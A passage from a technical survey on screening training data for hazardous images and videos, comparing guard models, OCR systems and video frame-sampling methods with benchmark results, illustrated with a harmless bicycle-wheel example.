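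PolicyShiftGuard scores lower on unfamiliar policies. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 86.8 on the kinds of policy it was trained on and 67.0 on policies held out from training. The 3-billion version fell from 85.6 to 47.8. A weapons-procedure policy would be at least as unfamiliar to the model as the held-out ones.

It's unclear whether guard models benefit from writing out their reasoning before they answer. GuardReasoner-VL always does so. Song and colleagues found that a version of PolicyShiftGuard trained to reason had an average F1 of 64.6, more than 12 points below the version that answers directly. Ant Group's SingGuard, however, did slightly better when it checked the rules one by one before answering. This slower method raised its accuracy under changed policies from 72.0% to 74.2%.

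SafeVision, from Xu and colleagues, also lets the developer choose whether a label comes with an explanation. Developers can add a new category by describing it in the prompt, without retraining the model. The team found that training on one kind of question per image made a model overfit and stop following the policy, so it wrote six different questions for each image. SafeVision reached 92.0% accuracy on the team's large test set and 91.3% on its harder one, 8.6 and 15.5 points above GPT-4o.

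### SingGuard under changed policies

Ant Group trained SingGuard on many versions of the same policy. Some prompts contained the full list of rules, others a single rule or a rewritten summary, and the label was always based on the version in the prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, four-fifths of the reward depended on a correct safe-or-unsafe verdict and one-fifth on naming the right rule. SingGuard writes a quick verdict before it reasons, and the later reasoning tended to support that verdict. The team therefore left the first token out of the reinforcement learning update, so that the reasoning could lead to a different verdict.

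The test for changed policies has 2,000 samples in four equal groups. *SingGuard* compares the model, using its slower method, with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without safety fine-tuning:

| Correct rating under the usual policy | Correct rating under the supplied policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe, because of a new rule | 0.5240 | 0.7580 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.9440 | 0.9160 |
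| Unsafe | Safe, because the old rule is gone | 0.7380 | 0.7220 |
| Safe | Unsafe, because of a new rule | 0.3800 | 0.5700 |
| Average accuracy | | 0.6465 | 0.7415 |

The rise from 0.6465 to 0.7415 is modest, given that a program that rates everything safe would score 0.5. The gain comes entirely from enforcing new rules better, since SingGuard is slightly worse than the general model at permitting what the policy permits. It still misses 43% of the samples that only a new rule prohibits.

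### Scores on pictures without text

Most guard models can also rate a picture with no accompanying text, which is closer to screening a corpus. Ant Group tested this on six kinds of picture. The mixed set in the table is UnsafeBench, an outside benchmark covering many kinds of harm, and all scores are F1:

| Model | Mixed | Pornography | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence | Average |
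|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
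| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SingGuard-4B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Weapons are among the easier subjects for most models. The images come from weapon-detection datasets, so the test measures whether a model recognises a weapon as an object. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 0.84 without any safety fine-tuning, probably because guns and knives are common in ordinary training data.

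Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 on the same pictures. Even with perfect precision, that would mean finding about one weapon image in 800.

F1 also doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly missed unsafe images or wrongly flagged harmless ones. On Ant Group's own test of bare images, the 8-billion-parameter SingGuard caught 96% of the unsafe images but, judging by its published precision, flagged about 15% of the harmless ones, most of which are sensitive by design. LLaVAShield, a guard for multi-turn conversations, caught 99% and flagged about two-thirds of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 53% and flagged about 8%.

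### Why the scores differ so much

One reason is that the Llama Guard models are designed to classify conversations, and a photograph of a rifle with no accompanying question is neither a request for help nor a response that provides it. Llama Guard 3 Vision may have followed its own policy correctly in passing pictures that the benchmark counted as errors. The same mismatch probably explains its 0.56% recall on LlavaGuard's test. It does recognise some harmful pictures, since it scored 0.83 on pornography. A developer who submitted each picture with a made-up question might get better results, but would also be measuring the effect of the question.

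Models also learn the style of the benchmark they train on. Piao and colleagues compared an untuned Qwen2.5-VL model with QwenGuard, which has the same architecture and was fine-tuned on LlavaGuard's data. They also trained a version of SafeGuard-VL on that data using reinforcement learning alone:

| Model | LlavaGuard's test | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench | General questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
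| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning raised QwenGuard's score on LlavaGuard's own test by 27 points, barely changed its score on UnsafeBench and lowered its scores on the other two tests. The model also lost some of its ability to follow instructions. When it was asked how many cars were approaching in a photograph and given three numbers to choose from, it wrote a safety assessment of the street. Reinforcement learning on the same data avoided most of this damage, though even SafeGuard-VL did slightly worse than the untuned model on SafeEditBench. SafeVision's 92.0% should be treated with similar caution because its training images and large test set came from the same collection process.

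A model trained on a fixed policy may keep applying it after the developer changes the rules. One of the five SafeEditBench policies explicitly permits weapons in historical exhibits, but QwenGuard still rated a revolver in a museum display unsafe.

Results can differ even for the same model on the same benchmark. Ant Group reports an F1 of 0.84 for GuardReasoner-VL on UnsafeBench, whereas Song and colleagues report 0.39 for its 7-billion-parameter version. For Llama Guard 4, they report 0.49 and 0.07, respectively. UnsafeBench has no written policy, so testers must choose which rules to put in the prompt. Piao and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's content policy. Different prompts probably explain part of the gap, and the teams may also have calculated averages differently. A developer should therefore compare guard models using the same prompt and images.

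### Writing a policy for weapons-relevant procedures

A weapons-procedure policy would have to describe what a viewer could learn from a picture, whereas most existing policies describe what the picture shows. LlavaGuard's format can express such a policy. If the procedure were building a bicycle wheel, to take a harmless example, the "should not" list could prohibit pictures that show the steps in order or give a measurement a builder would need. The "can" list could permit finished wheels, people riding, and diagrams that name the parts without explaining how to assemble them.

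Phrases such as "would need" still require the model to make a difficult judgement. Song and colleagues avoid this when they label their data by asking only about visible facts, such as whether a picture contains a weapon or a medical setting. A fixed rule then turns the answers into a label. For the wheel policy, the rule might be:

flag if (shows wheel-building) and (shows ordered steps or gives measurements)

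Asking separate questions about an image makes errors easier to trace, because a reviewer can see which answer caused a flag. The developer can also tighten the rule without anyone looking at the images again. The three models that answered Song and colleagues' questions all agreed on 97.5% of them. But for a weapons policy, checking the first condition may take specialist knowledge, and three models that all lack it could agree on the wrong answer.

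A policy that names only broad categories is safe to share but gives the model little help in distinguishing a hazardous diagram from a textbook figure. A policy detailed enough to help would reveal which details matter, so a developer would probably have to keep it private and run it on a self-hosted model.

The prompt should contain as few rules as possible. Ant Group found that checking a picture against one rule at a time was more reliable than putting all the rules in one prompt, apparently because unrelated rules interfere with the model's judgment. Separate checks normally take longer, but *SingGuard* describes a way to run them in parallel while processing the picture only once.

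Xu and colleagues improved their policy by collecting the pictures that SafeVision misclassified and having GPT-4o add definitions for content that the policy did not cover. A developer could improve a weapons policy the same way, with specialists reviewing the errors. The developer could also adapt the idea behind SafeEditBench by making two versions of each test diagram, one with the arrows and measurements and one without. If a guard model gives both nearly the same score, it is responding to the topic rather than the instructions.

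If no wording of the policy works well enough, a developer with suitable examples could fine-tune a model on them. Fine-tuning takes little compute. Helff and colleagues trained each version of LlavaGuard in less than four hours on five GPUs, or under 20 GPU-hours.

None of the published scores measures how well a guard model recognises instructions for making weapons, and Ant Group reports no separate result for SingGuard's categories on weapons-making and weapons of mass destruction. The test of new rules is a closer guide than the score of 0.98 on pictures of finished weapons. In that test, SingGuard caught 76% of the samples that were unsafe under both the usual policy and the new rule, and 57% of those that only the new rule prohibited. A hazardous diagram that looks like ordinary chemistry is more like the second group. SingGuard could do better than 57% on such diagrams because it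 has had some training on weapons-making, or worse because the new rules in the test concern general subjects such as sport, health and finance, which take less technical knowledge to recognise.

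## Reading the text inside images and scanned pages

A guard model has to judge from the picture itself whether it teaches anything. Lecture slides, scanned manuals, labelled diagrams, handwritten notes and whiteboards in video are easier to screen because most of their content is writing. A developer can extract the words from the image with optical character recognition (OCR) and send them to a text hazard classifier like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

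Images that contain writing are common in training data. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-spotting program on about 2 billion images from LAION-2B, part of LAION-5B, and found writing in 54.6% of them. The share on the web as a whole is probably lower, because LAION kept only image-caption pairs that CLIP rated as similar, and CLIP gives higher scores to images whose captions repeat the writing in them. Even so, about 420 million of the 1.08 billion images with writing had captions that shared no word with it, so a caption search would miss that writing.

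### The steps from picture to verdict

1. **Detect.** A small classifier estimates the probability that an image contains writing, and images below a threshold skip the remaining steps.
2. **Recognise.** An OCR system converts the writing into characters.
3. **Restore the reading order.** On a slide with two columns, a program that reads straight across would mix the sentences of one column with those of the other.
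4. **Join.** The developer adds the recognised text to the caption or, in an interleaved corpus, puts it back into the page where the picture stood, so that the classifier has the context.
5. **Classify.** The text hazard classifier scores the result as it would any other document.

*Rosetta* (2018) describes a Facebook system that extracted text from more than a billion public images and video frames a day, in many languages and on ordinary processors. The system sent the text to classifiers that looked for hate speech and other policy violations. Facebook did not publish how often text extraction and classification together caught a violation.

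In a corpus like LAION-2B, the first step would remove fewer than half the images. Filtering by word count would remove many more, since only about 2% of the images had more than 100 separate words. Those are still some 40 million images, and Lin and colleagues' program handled them poorly. They are also the images most like a page of a manual, so they need a system built for dense text.

### Two families of OCR

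The older type of OCR system, which includes Tesseract, EasyOCR and the PP-OCR series, works in two stages. A detector draws boxes around words or lines, then a recogniser converts each box into characters. The models are small (1.5 to 34.5 million parameters in the 2026 version of PP-OCR), and they return the position of each word, which makes mistakes easy to check. But if the detector misses a word, the recogniser never receives it.

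Facebook's recogniser predicted text one character at a time, so it could transcribe words that never appeared in its training data. This is useful for a hazard filter because blocklist terms are rare words.

The newer family consists of VLMs that take an image of a page and write out its text, formulas and tables in order. The best known in 2025 were olmOCR, DeepSeek-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL. In *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from automatic pass-or-fail checks on its output. According to a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, the checks covered whether a passage was present, whether the text was in the right order and whether the model had started repeating itself. PaddleOCR-VL is a hybrid that divides the page into regions, then reads each with a small VLM. Several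 of the most accurate systems of 2026 have the same design.

### How accurately they read a page

The usual benchmark is OmniDocBench, whose current version has 1,651 PDF pages. Its overall score is the average of separate scores for text, formulas and tables. The text score is

100 × (1 − d / L)

where d is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct text, and L is the length of the longer of the two. A system that reads "seek" as "seck", a real error from *Cleaning Dirty Books* (2021), has d = 1 and L = 4, so it scores 75 on that word.

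Scores on OmniDocBench are now so high that they say little about which system is better. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces a harder test, PureDocBench, with 1,475 newly generated pages that models are unlikely to have met in training. Each page exists in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a "real" version, which is a phone photograph, a photographed screen or a screenshot compressed by social media. In the table, a dash marks a model for which Li and colleagues list no OmniDocBench score:

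| System | Parameters | OmniDocBench v1.6 | PureDocBench, clean | PureDocBench, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 1.2 billion | 96.91 | 87.16 | 69.08 |
| OvisOCR3 | 0.8 billion | 96.74 | 85.89 | 78.05 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 0.9 billion | 96.34 | 64.46 | 54.24 |
| GLM-OCR | 0.9 billion | 95.22 | 68.65 | 58.31 |
| olmOCR 2 | 7 billion | – | 69.36 | 56.10 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 3 billion | – | 55.53 | 43.60 |
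| GLM-5.3-Flash, a general VLM | 320 billion (18 billion active) | – | 83.04 | 74.99 |

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and TeleOCR are less than a point apart on OmniDocBench but more than 20 apart on clean PureDocBench pages. Tuning to a familiar public benchmark probably explains part of this. The three best-known models of 2025 have all fallen behind. The figures for OvisOCR3 come from its developers at Alibaba, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*. In their own run, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 70.52 on the clean pages instead of 64.46, so a gap of a few points between systems means little.

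These overall scores are a rough guide for hazard screening, because a classifier can often identify the subject of a page from a jumbled table as long as the words are there. The text scores on PureDocBench matter more. The best of the 58 models it tested averaged 78.0 on text across the three versions of each page. The score also falls when a model skips a passage, so 78.0 does not mean the model misread 22% of the characters.

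### Where recognition fails

Difficulty reading old scans is a serious weakness for a weapons filter, since many technical manuals exist only as scans. On olmOCR-Bench, a set of about 7,000 pass-or-fail checks on PDF pages, the VLM described in *dots.ocr* (2025) passed 99.5% of the checks on ordinary text but only 40.9% of those on old scans. No other system in the comparison passed more than 43% on old scans. Newer models probably do better.

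Handwriting is also harder to read than print. In one benchmark, OvisOCR3 correctly read 95% of the text samples and 76% of the handwritten mathematical expressions. Printed formulas are difficult too, and the best formula score on PureDocBench was 77.8.

Most systems struggle with tables that continue on the next page. In Alibaba's own test, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 recognised 28% of such continuations and OvisOCR3 recognised 98%. Omissions within a page are harder to notice. One model dropped a single label and its percentage from a clean PureDocBench page but transcribed the neighbouring entries correctly.

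Poor image quality affects the two families differently. Li and colleagues compare systems on OmniDocBench pages that researchers printed or displayed and then captured again. PP-StructureV3, a toolkit of the older kind, scored 84.68 on scans and 37.98 on skewed photographs, while every VLM-based system listed scored above 85 in every condition. Photographs taken in less controlled conditions are harder. According to *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), five specialised models scored between 77 and 85 on the Wild-OmniDocBench set.

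None of these tests uses video frames, where writing is often small, blurred or partly hidden behind the speaker. Photographed screens are the nearest substitute, so a developer would have to measure accuracy on video frames separately.

Until recently, text-recognition models read **non-Latin scripts** much less accurately than Latin ones. On MDPBench, which covers digital and photographed pages in 17 languages, OvisOCR2 scored 80.1 on Latin scripts and 56.4 on the rest, while its successor scored 89.5 and 88.0. Li and colleagues report that typical errors include missing accents, characters replaced with lookalikes from another script, and right-to-left text in the wrong order. A developer who screens a multilingual corpus with an older model would therefore miss more hazardous pages in some languages than in others.

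VLMs also sometimes write fluent text that is not on the page, which older systems rarely do. A bug once kept blank pages out of olmOCR 2's training data, and the model then invented text when it received a blank page. Fixing the bug did not change the model's benchmark score, so the benchmark had not detected the problem. Invented text could make a harmless page look hazardous. A model can make a hazardous page look harmless by replacing a rare technical word with a common one, which is worse for a filter because the output looks correct. Some developers now test for this by altering letters in words and checking whether the model preserves the alterations.

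### What misread words do to a classifier

Studies disagree about how much OCR errors matter to later processing. van Strien, Beelen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the impact of OCR quality on downstream NLP tasks*, found that the errors consistently harmed tasks such as recognising names, analysing grammar and searching documents. KB Lab, part of the Dutch national library, tested document classification on newspapers, journals and books, and found that OCR text did not generally make results worse and sometimes improved them. *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (2019) cites an earlier finding that text classification could withstand up to 40% noise.

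These results are compatible if the harm from OCR errors depends on the task. Sorting a newspaper article by subject draws on hundreds of words, so the classifier can tolerate errors in some of them, while a search for a particular fact may depend on a single word. Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) found in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* that OCR mistakes can cause substantial failures in document search even when few characters are wrong. By the same reasoning, OCR errors should affect the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* more than its classifier, because the blocklist looks for exact terms while the classifier processes whole passages.

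Suppose a developer screens for instructions on building bicycle wheels with a blocklist that includes "rim" and "truing" (straightening a wheel). As in *Deep Ignorance*, only documents with at least two blocklist terms go on to the classifier. A 1,000-character slide contains the sentence "Set the rim in the truing stand" and no other blocklist terms. The OCR system reads "ri" as "n", an error pattern that *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) lists as typical, and outputs "Set the nm in the truing stand". The slide now has only one blocklist term, so it enters the corpus without further review. Its text score is 99.8 because the output differs from the original by only two character edits.

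Adding "nm" to the blocklist would catch this slide, but it would also match many physics pages, where "nm" means nanometre. A better fix is to require only one blocklist term for OCR text. The developer could also skip the blocklist and classify all recognised text, which probably adds little computation once a VLM has read the page.

Exact matching deteriorates quickly as character errors increase. If a share e of characters is wrong and errors are independent, a term of n letters is read correctly with a probability of roughly (1 − e)ⁿ. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) reports average character error rates of 5.2% for French, 9.9% for English and 28.2% for German in one collection of noisy text. At those rates, a ten-letter term would be read correctly 59%, 35% and 4% of the time. Repetition helps, and a term that appears five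 times in the English text would be read correctly at least once in about 89% of cases. But a short slide has few repetitions, and real errors are not independent, because a system tends to misread the same word in the same typeface the same way.

Classifiers tolerate text-recognition errors better than blocklists do, but the errors can still mislead them. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, found that classifiers fine-tuned on clean text were not robust to real transcripts of handwriting. One misread character can change the words around it. In one case, a Chinese sentence meaning "the tortoise meditated" was transcribed as "jet black box".

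To help a classifier cope with OCR errors, one group of researchers added simulated errors to clean text that already had labels. They compared clean passages with OCR transcripts of the same passages, counted how often each word was replaced by another, and introduced errors at similar rates. During training, they also penalised the classifier when it gave the clean and damaged copies of a passage different scores. This improved results on all three of their datasets. A developer could prepare a hazard classifier for OCR text in the same way, without collecting new hazardous examples. The training set should also include lists of diagram labels with no surrounding prose, because text extracted from a diagram is very different from an article.

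Another safeguard is to estimate how badly OCR has misread a page. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a small model that marks likely OCR errors word by word, without needing the correct text. Pages with many marked errors could go to an image guard model instead. This would catch garbled output, but probably not fluent text that a VLM hallucinates.

### Pictures without enough words

OCR recovers nothing from a silent video of hands building a wheel. A drawing of a hub with arrows showing where each spoke goes would yield at most a few numbers and part names, which a text classifier would rightly label harmless. OCR recovers the words in a flowchart's boxes but may lose the arrows that put them in order. Li and colleagues note that whole-page benchmarks mostly leave out flowcharts and chemical structures, so accuracy on them is largely unknown.

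Some page readers now describe figures as well as transcribe text. OvisOCR3 writes a caption for each figure and can convert a flowchart into text that records its connections. On Alibaba's test of 372 figures, its captions scored 6.93 out of 10, compared with 7.30 for Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model that also did the scoring. A text classifier could judge these descriptions, but it would miss any relevant detail they omit, and a caption of at most 100 words will leave out much of a dense diagram.

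For images that are not on any hash list, OCR followed by a text classifier is the most mature part of a visual hazard filter. Companies have run OCR on billions of images, and *Deep Ignorance* published a test of the text filter. The Olmo 3 developers' work on academic PDFs has shown that reading pages at the scale of a training corpus is practical. The weakest point of this method is that no published study measures a hazard classifier's recall on text recovered from images. In a simple experiment, a developer could turn labelled documents into page images, print and photograph some of them, run OCR on every version, and compare the classifier's recall on the results with its recall on the original text. The documents could be the proxy papers from *Deep Ignorance* or pages on a harmless topic, such as building bicycle wheels.

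## Choosing frames from long instructional videos

Text recognition and image guard models both work on still pictures, so a developer screening video has to choose which frames to give them. One hour of video at 24 frames per second contains 86,400 frames. Taking one frame per second leaves 3,600, which is still too many for most VLMs to process together. InternVL2, an open VLM, turns each frame into 256 tokens (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, *SafeWatch*, 2024), so 3,600 frames would take about 920,000 tokens. Developers therefore often cap the number of frames per video, but in a long video a low cap can skip entire steps of a procedure.

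### The chance of catching a step

The simplest method is uniform sampling, which takes one frame every T seconds. Suppose a step is visible for d seconds and could fall anywhere in the video. The probability that at least one sampled frame shows it is

P = d / T if d is shorter than T, and 1 otherwise

With a cap of 20 frames, a one-hour video gets a frame every 180 seconds. A 30-second step then has a probability of 30/180 of appearing in the sample, or one in six. The table gives the same calculation for other caps and steps:

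| Frames from a one-hour video | Seconds between frames | 10-second step | 30-second step | 2-minute step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 450 | 2% | 7% | 27% |
| 20 | 180 | 6% | 17% | 67% |
| 64 | 56 | 18% | 53% | 100% |
| 120 | 30 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 360 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are upper limits on a filter's recall for a single step. If a guard model recognises 90% of the frames that show the step, a 20-frame cap reduces its recall on a 30-second step to 15%. A hand or motion blur may also hide the work in the sampled frame. If only half of the frames in a step are clear, the chance of sampling a clear one drops from one in six to one in twelve.

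Sampled frames are more likely to land somewhere in a whole procedure than on a particular step. Ten consecutive 30-second steps last 300 seconds, so sampling a frame every 180 seconds always captures one or two of them. That may reveal the subject of the video but not the order of the steps.

Short videos are much less of a problem. In a ten-minute video, the average length in Hochlehnert and colleagues' collection, 20 frames are 30 seconds apart, so they catch any step that lasts 30 seconds or more. Twenty frames from every video in that collection would total 1.6 billion, about 3% of the number at one frame per second. A fixed cap saves the most work on the longest videos, such as recorded lectures and uncut demonstrations, but it also misses the most in them. A developer could avoid this by fixing the interval between frames instead of the number.

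### Finding the cuts

Most edited videos consist of shots, which are stretches that a camera recorded without interruption. Frames within a shot tend to look alike, so a developer can find the boundaries between shots and take one or two frames from each. The usual tool is a small neural network that Souček and Lokoč (2020) describe in *TransNet V2*. It works in four steps:

1. It shrinks every frame to 48 by 27 pixels.
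2. It processes 100 frames at a time, looking for patterns across both space and time, and compares the colours and other features of each frame with those of the 50 frames before it and the 50 after it.
3. It gives each frame a probability of being the middle of a transition. It uses only the results for the central 50 frames, because the others have too little context on one side.
4. It treats frames with a probability above 0.5 as transitions, and everything between two transitions as a shot.

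Souček and Lokoč trained the network mostly on artificial transitions, made by joining two random pieces of video with a hard cut or a dissolve. On their validation videos from ClipShots, a collection of online videos, the network had an F1 score of 66.4 when trained only on real transitions and 77.0 when trained on the final mixture of 85% artificial and 15% real transitions.

The finished network scored 77.9 on the ClipShots test set, 96.2 on a BBC nature series and 93.9 on a set of Italian broadcasts. Instructional videos from the web are probably more like ClipShots than like a BBC documentary. Errors in the test labels may explain part of the lower ClipShots score, since the team found unmarked stretches and wrongly marked frames. The network can also mistake sudden movement for a cut and miss long or unusual transitions.

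PySceneDetect, an older tool that looks for abrupt changes between frames, runs on ordinary processors but is less accurate than TransNet V2. *CineTrans* (2025), a paper on video generation, compared the two by hand and found that PySceneDetect divided videos correctly 65.5% of the time and TransNet V2 87.0%.

Newer detectors mostly reduce false alarms. A camera shake or a flash changes the picture sharply, but the scene soon looks as it did before. *PERSIST* (Lin, Stippel and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a detector to count a change as a boundary only if the scene stays different afterwards. On 2,727 videos chosen for such misleading events, it made roughly half as many false detections as TransNet V2 while finding the same share of real transitions. On ordinary benchmarks the two performed about equally.

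The PERSIST detector learned to ignore misleading events, including the appearance of on-screen text. This helps with video editing but could be a drawback for a hazard filter, because a caption such as "Step 4" in an instructional video often marks the moment a developer would want to sample.

### Demonstrations without cuts

Shot detection works well on edited tutorials. If a 12-minute video about building a wheel has 60 shots, taking one frame from each will probably capture most of the steps. If the same build is filmed in one hour-long take with the camera on a tripod, the video is a single shot, however accurate the detector is. Taking one frame per shot would then give one frame for the whole hour, and a 30-second step would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in it. Recorded lectures and laboratory demonstrations are often filmed this way.

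Sampling at regular intervals inside each shot solves the problem. The pipeline for *Kairos* (2026), a dataset for training video models, detects shots with TransNet V2 and then takes one frame per second within each. Its developers prefer a spurious boundary to a missed one, because a spurious boundary only adds a redundant frame. For each shot, the pipeline describes the first frame in full and the later frames only by what has changed since. This could suit a fixed-camera demonstration very well, since the bench and tools stay the same and the changes show the procedure. However, one frame per second again produces 3,600 frames per hour.

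### Keeping frames that look different

A developer can reduce that number by comparing frame embeddings. The program keeps the first frame, then keeps a later frame only if its similarity to the last kept frame is below a threshold such as 0.95. A tour of a bicycle shop would yield many frames because the view keeps changing, while a video of one person talking to the camera would yield very few.

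A fixed-camera demonstration can look almost as static as a talking head. After a wheel builder threads another spoke, the frame still shows the same hands, hub and rim, and the new spoke covers only a few pixels. CLIP-style models can give visibly different pictures a similarity above 0.95, so the program might discard the frame that shows the new step. It would also keep useless frames, for example when someone walks past the bench or the light changes. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would keep more of the useful frames but also many more useless ones.

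Comparing frames by pixels instead of embeddings has similar weaknesses. It can detect small movements that an embedding misses, but it cannot distinguish a new step from a hand that moves and returns.

### Keeping frames that match a description

Query-guided selection scores every candidate frame against a written description, such as "hands assembling a bicycle wheel", and keeps the best matches. For a one-hour video sampled at one frame per second, this means embedding 3,600 frames. The method is most useful when the relevant part is short. If a one-hour shop tour includes 30 seconds of wheel-building, uniform sampling with 20 frames will miss it five times out of six, whereas query-guided selection will probably take most of its 20 frames from those 30 seconds.

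Keeping the 20 frames that best match a description works much worse when the entire video matches it. In a one-hour demonstration of wheel-building, nearly every frame gets a similar score, so small differences in lighting or hand position determine which 20 are kept. They could all come from the same minute. A simple remedy is to divide the video into 20 equal parts and keep the best match from each.

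The developer also has to know which procedures to describe, because a prompt for one kind will not find another. Small changes in wording can select different frames. Broad descriptions are safer than narrow ones, as in the first stage of a cascade.

### Following speech and on-screen text

In a narrated demonstration, the speech can mark a new step even when the picture hardly changes. Speech-recognition software can produce a transcript with a time for each word, so a developer can sample frames where the speaker announces a step, gives a measurement or says "next". The action rarely happens at exactly the same time as the speech. If the speaker says "now thread the last spoke" at 12:40, the hands may do it between 12:45 and 13:15, so the developer should take several frames from the following minute.

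An hour of continuous speech contains around 9,000 words, which a text hazard classifier can screen without any frames. If the narration explains the whole procedure, the transcript may be enough to justify removing the video. Frames matter most when the speaker says "do it like this" and shows the rest.

On-screen text can be used in the same way. A program can check one frame per second for text and keep a frame whenever the text changes. Catching a title that stays on screen for three seconds requires checking a frame at least every three seconds, or 1,200 frames per hour, but the check needs only a small text detector.

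Both methods fail on videos without speech or captions, and many demonstrations have only music. Uniform sampling is safest for these videos because its chance of catching a step depends only on how long the step is visible.

### How SafeWatch selects frames and parts of frames

Chen and colleagues built SafeWatch, an 8-billion-parameter video guard model, by fine-tuning InternVL2 to describe a video, judge it against six written policies and explain the judgement.

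SafeWatch first divides the video into events. An event is a stretch in which people behave consistently, so it may span several shots. To train a network to find events, the team ran an existing shot detector on 742 videos and had people correct the boundaries, mostly by merging shots. The network is based on TransNet V2. On 74 held-out videos, it had an F1 score of 94.6, compared with 82.4 for TransNet V2 itself, which was trained to find shots. SafeWatch then takes one frame from each event, which the team found to be the best balance of accuracy and computation.

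Splitting a video into events could work better for one-take demonstrations than splitting it into shots. One published example from the dataset divides a 65-second surveillance video into four events: an ordinary street scene, a man looking around, the man pulling at a parked bicycle, and the man dragging it away. The video appears to come from a single fixed camera, so a shot detector would probably have found no boundaries. But the steps of work at a bench are harder to tell apart than the stages of a theft, because a person may stand in the same place with the same tools for an hour. If the network treated that hour as one event, SafeWatch would assess all of it from one frame.

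The second stage processes the policies in parallel. A VLM normally processes a long policy document from start to finish, and a rule's position can affect how much weight it gets. In InternVL2, the attention a policy received correlated at −0.90 with its position in the prompt and at 0.01 with whether the video broke that policy. SafeWatch encodes each policy separately, so that no policy can influence another, and gives them all the same position. The correlation with position changed to −0.09, and the correlation with violations rose to 0.73. Developers could use the same method to add a weapons-procedure policy without weakening the others.

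The third stage discards parts of frames. Each token represents a small patch of a frame, and SafeWatch measures how relevant each patch is to each policy compared with the other policies. If a patch has raw scores of 6 for violence, 3 for illegal activities and 1 for misinformation, its relevance to violence is 6/10. SafeWatch then keeps only the patches most relevant to each policy. Removing up to 90% of the patches lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing 95% lowered average accuracy from 72.6% to 65.3%, and removing 99% lowered it to 55.9%.

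This pruning reduces the computation needed to process frames the sampler has already chosen, but it cannot recover a step that falls between them. It may also be riskier for diagrams and labels than for violence. A fight fills much of the frame, whereas the measurement that makes a picture hazardous may occupy only one or two patches. If the model has not learned that such patches matter, they will be among the first it discards.

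### SafeWatch's data and results

SafeWatch-Bench is a dataset of 2 million videos in six categories. To label each event, one model proposed a label, others supported or opposed it, and a stronger model decided whether they agreed. People then checked samples from each batch of 64 videos and sent back about 14% of the batches for new labels. The training set has 199,604 of the videos, and the test set has 1,420, of which 830 are real and 590 came from video generators.

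The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two columns are averages over the six categories. Illegal activities is one of those categories, and firearms is a policy that was absent from SafeWatch's training:

| Model | Real videos | Generated videos | Illegal activities (real videos) | Firearms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 24.6 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 32.3 |
| LlavaGuard 34B | 20.1 | 22.9 | 17.5 | 77.4 |
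| InternVL2-8B | 29.1 | 34.2 | 24.4 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.5 | 42.8 | 49.5 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 85.6 |
| SafeWatch | 72.6 | 72.0 | 64.8 | 87.8 |

The two image guards judged uniformly sampled frames one at a time, and a video counted as flagged if any of its frames was flagged. This workaround partly explains their low scores. The prompt also had a large effect. When the models only had to name the violated categories, without a description or an explanation, GPT-4o reached 82.2% and SafeWatch 91.4%, so the gap shrank from 29 points to 9.

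A later test produced much lower figures for SafeWatch. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competing video guard, reports that SafeWatch's average accuracy on the generated videos was 59.5%, about the same as GPT-5.4's 59.1%. The new test counted safe videos as a separate category, whereas Chen and colleagues had included them in each of the six categories, so a model could raise its original score for illegal activities by correctly passing harmless videos. SafeWatch's accuracy for illegal activities on generated videos was 76.2% in the original test and 23.1% in the new one. The lower figure is closer to what a filter's recall would be.

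Nahin and colleagues also found mislabelled videos when they checked a random sample of the training data. Only 6.5% of the dataset is public, so other researchers cannot check the rest.

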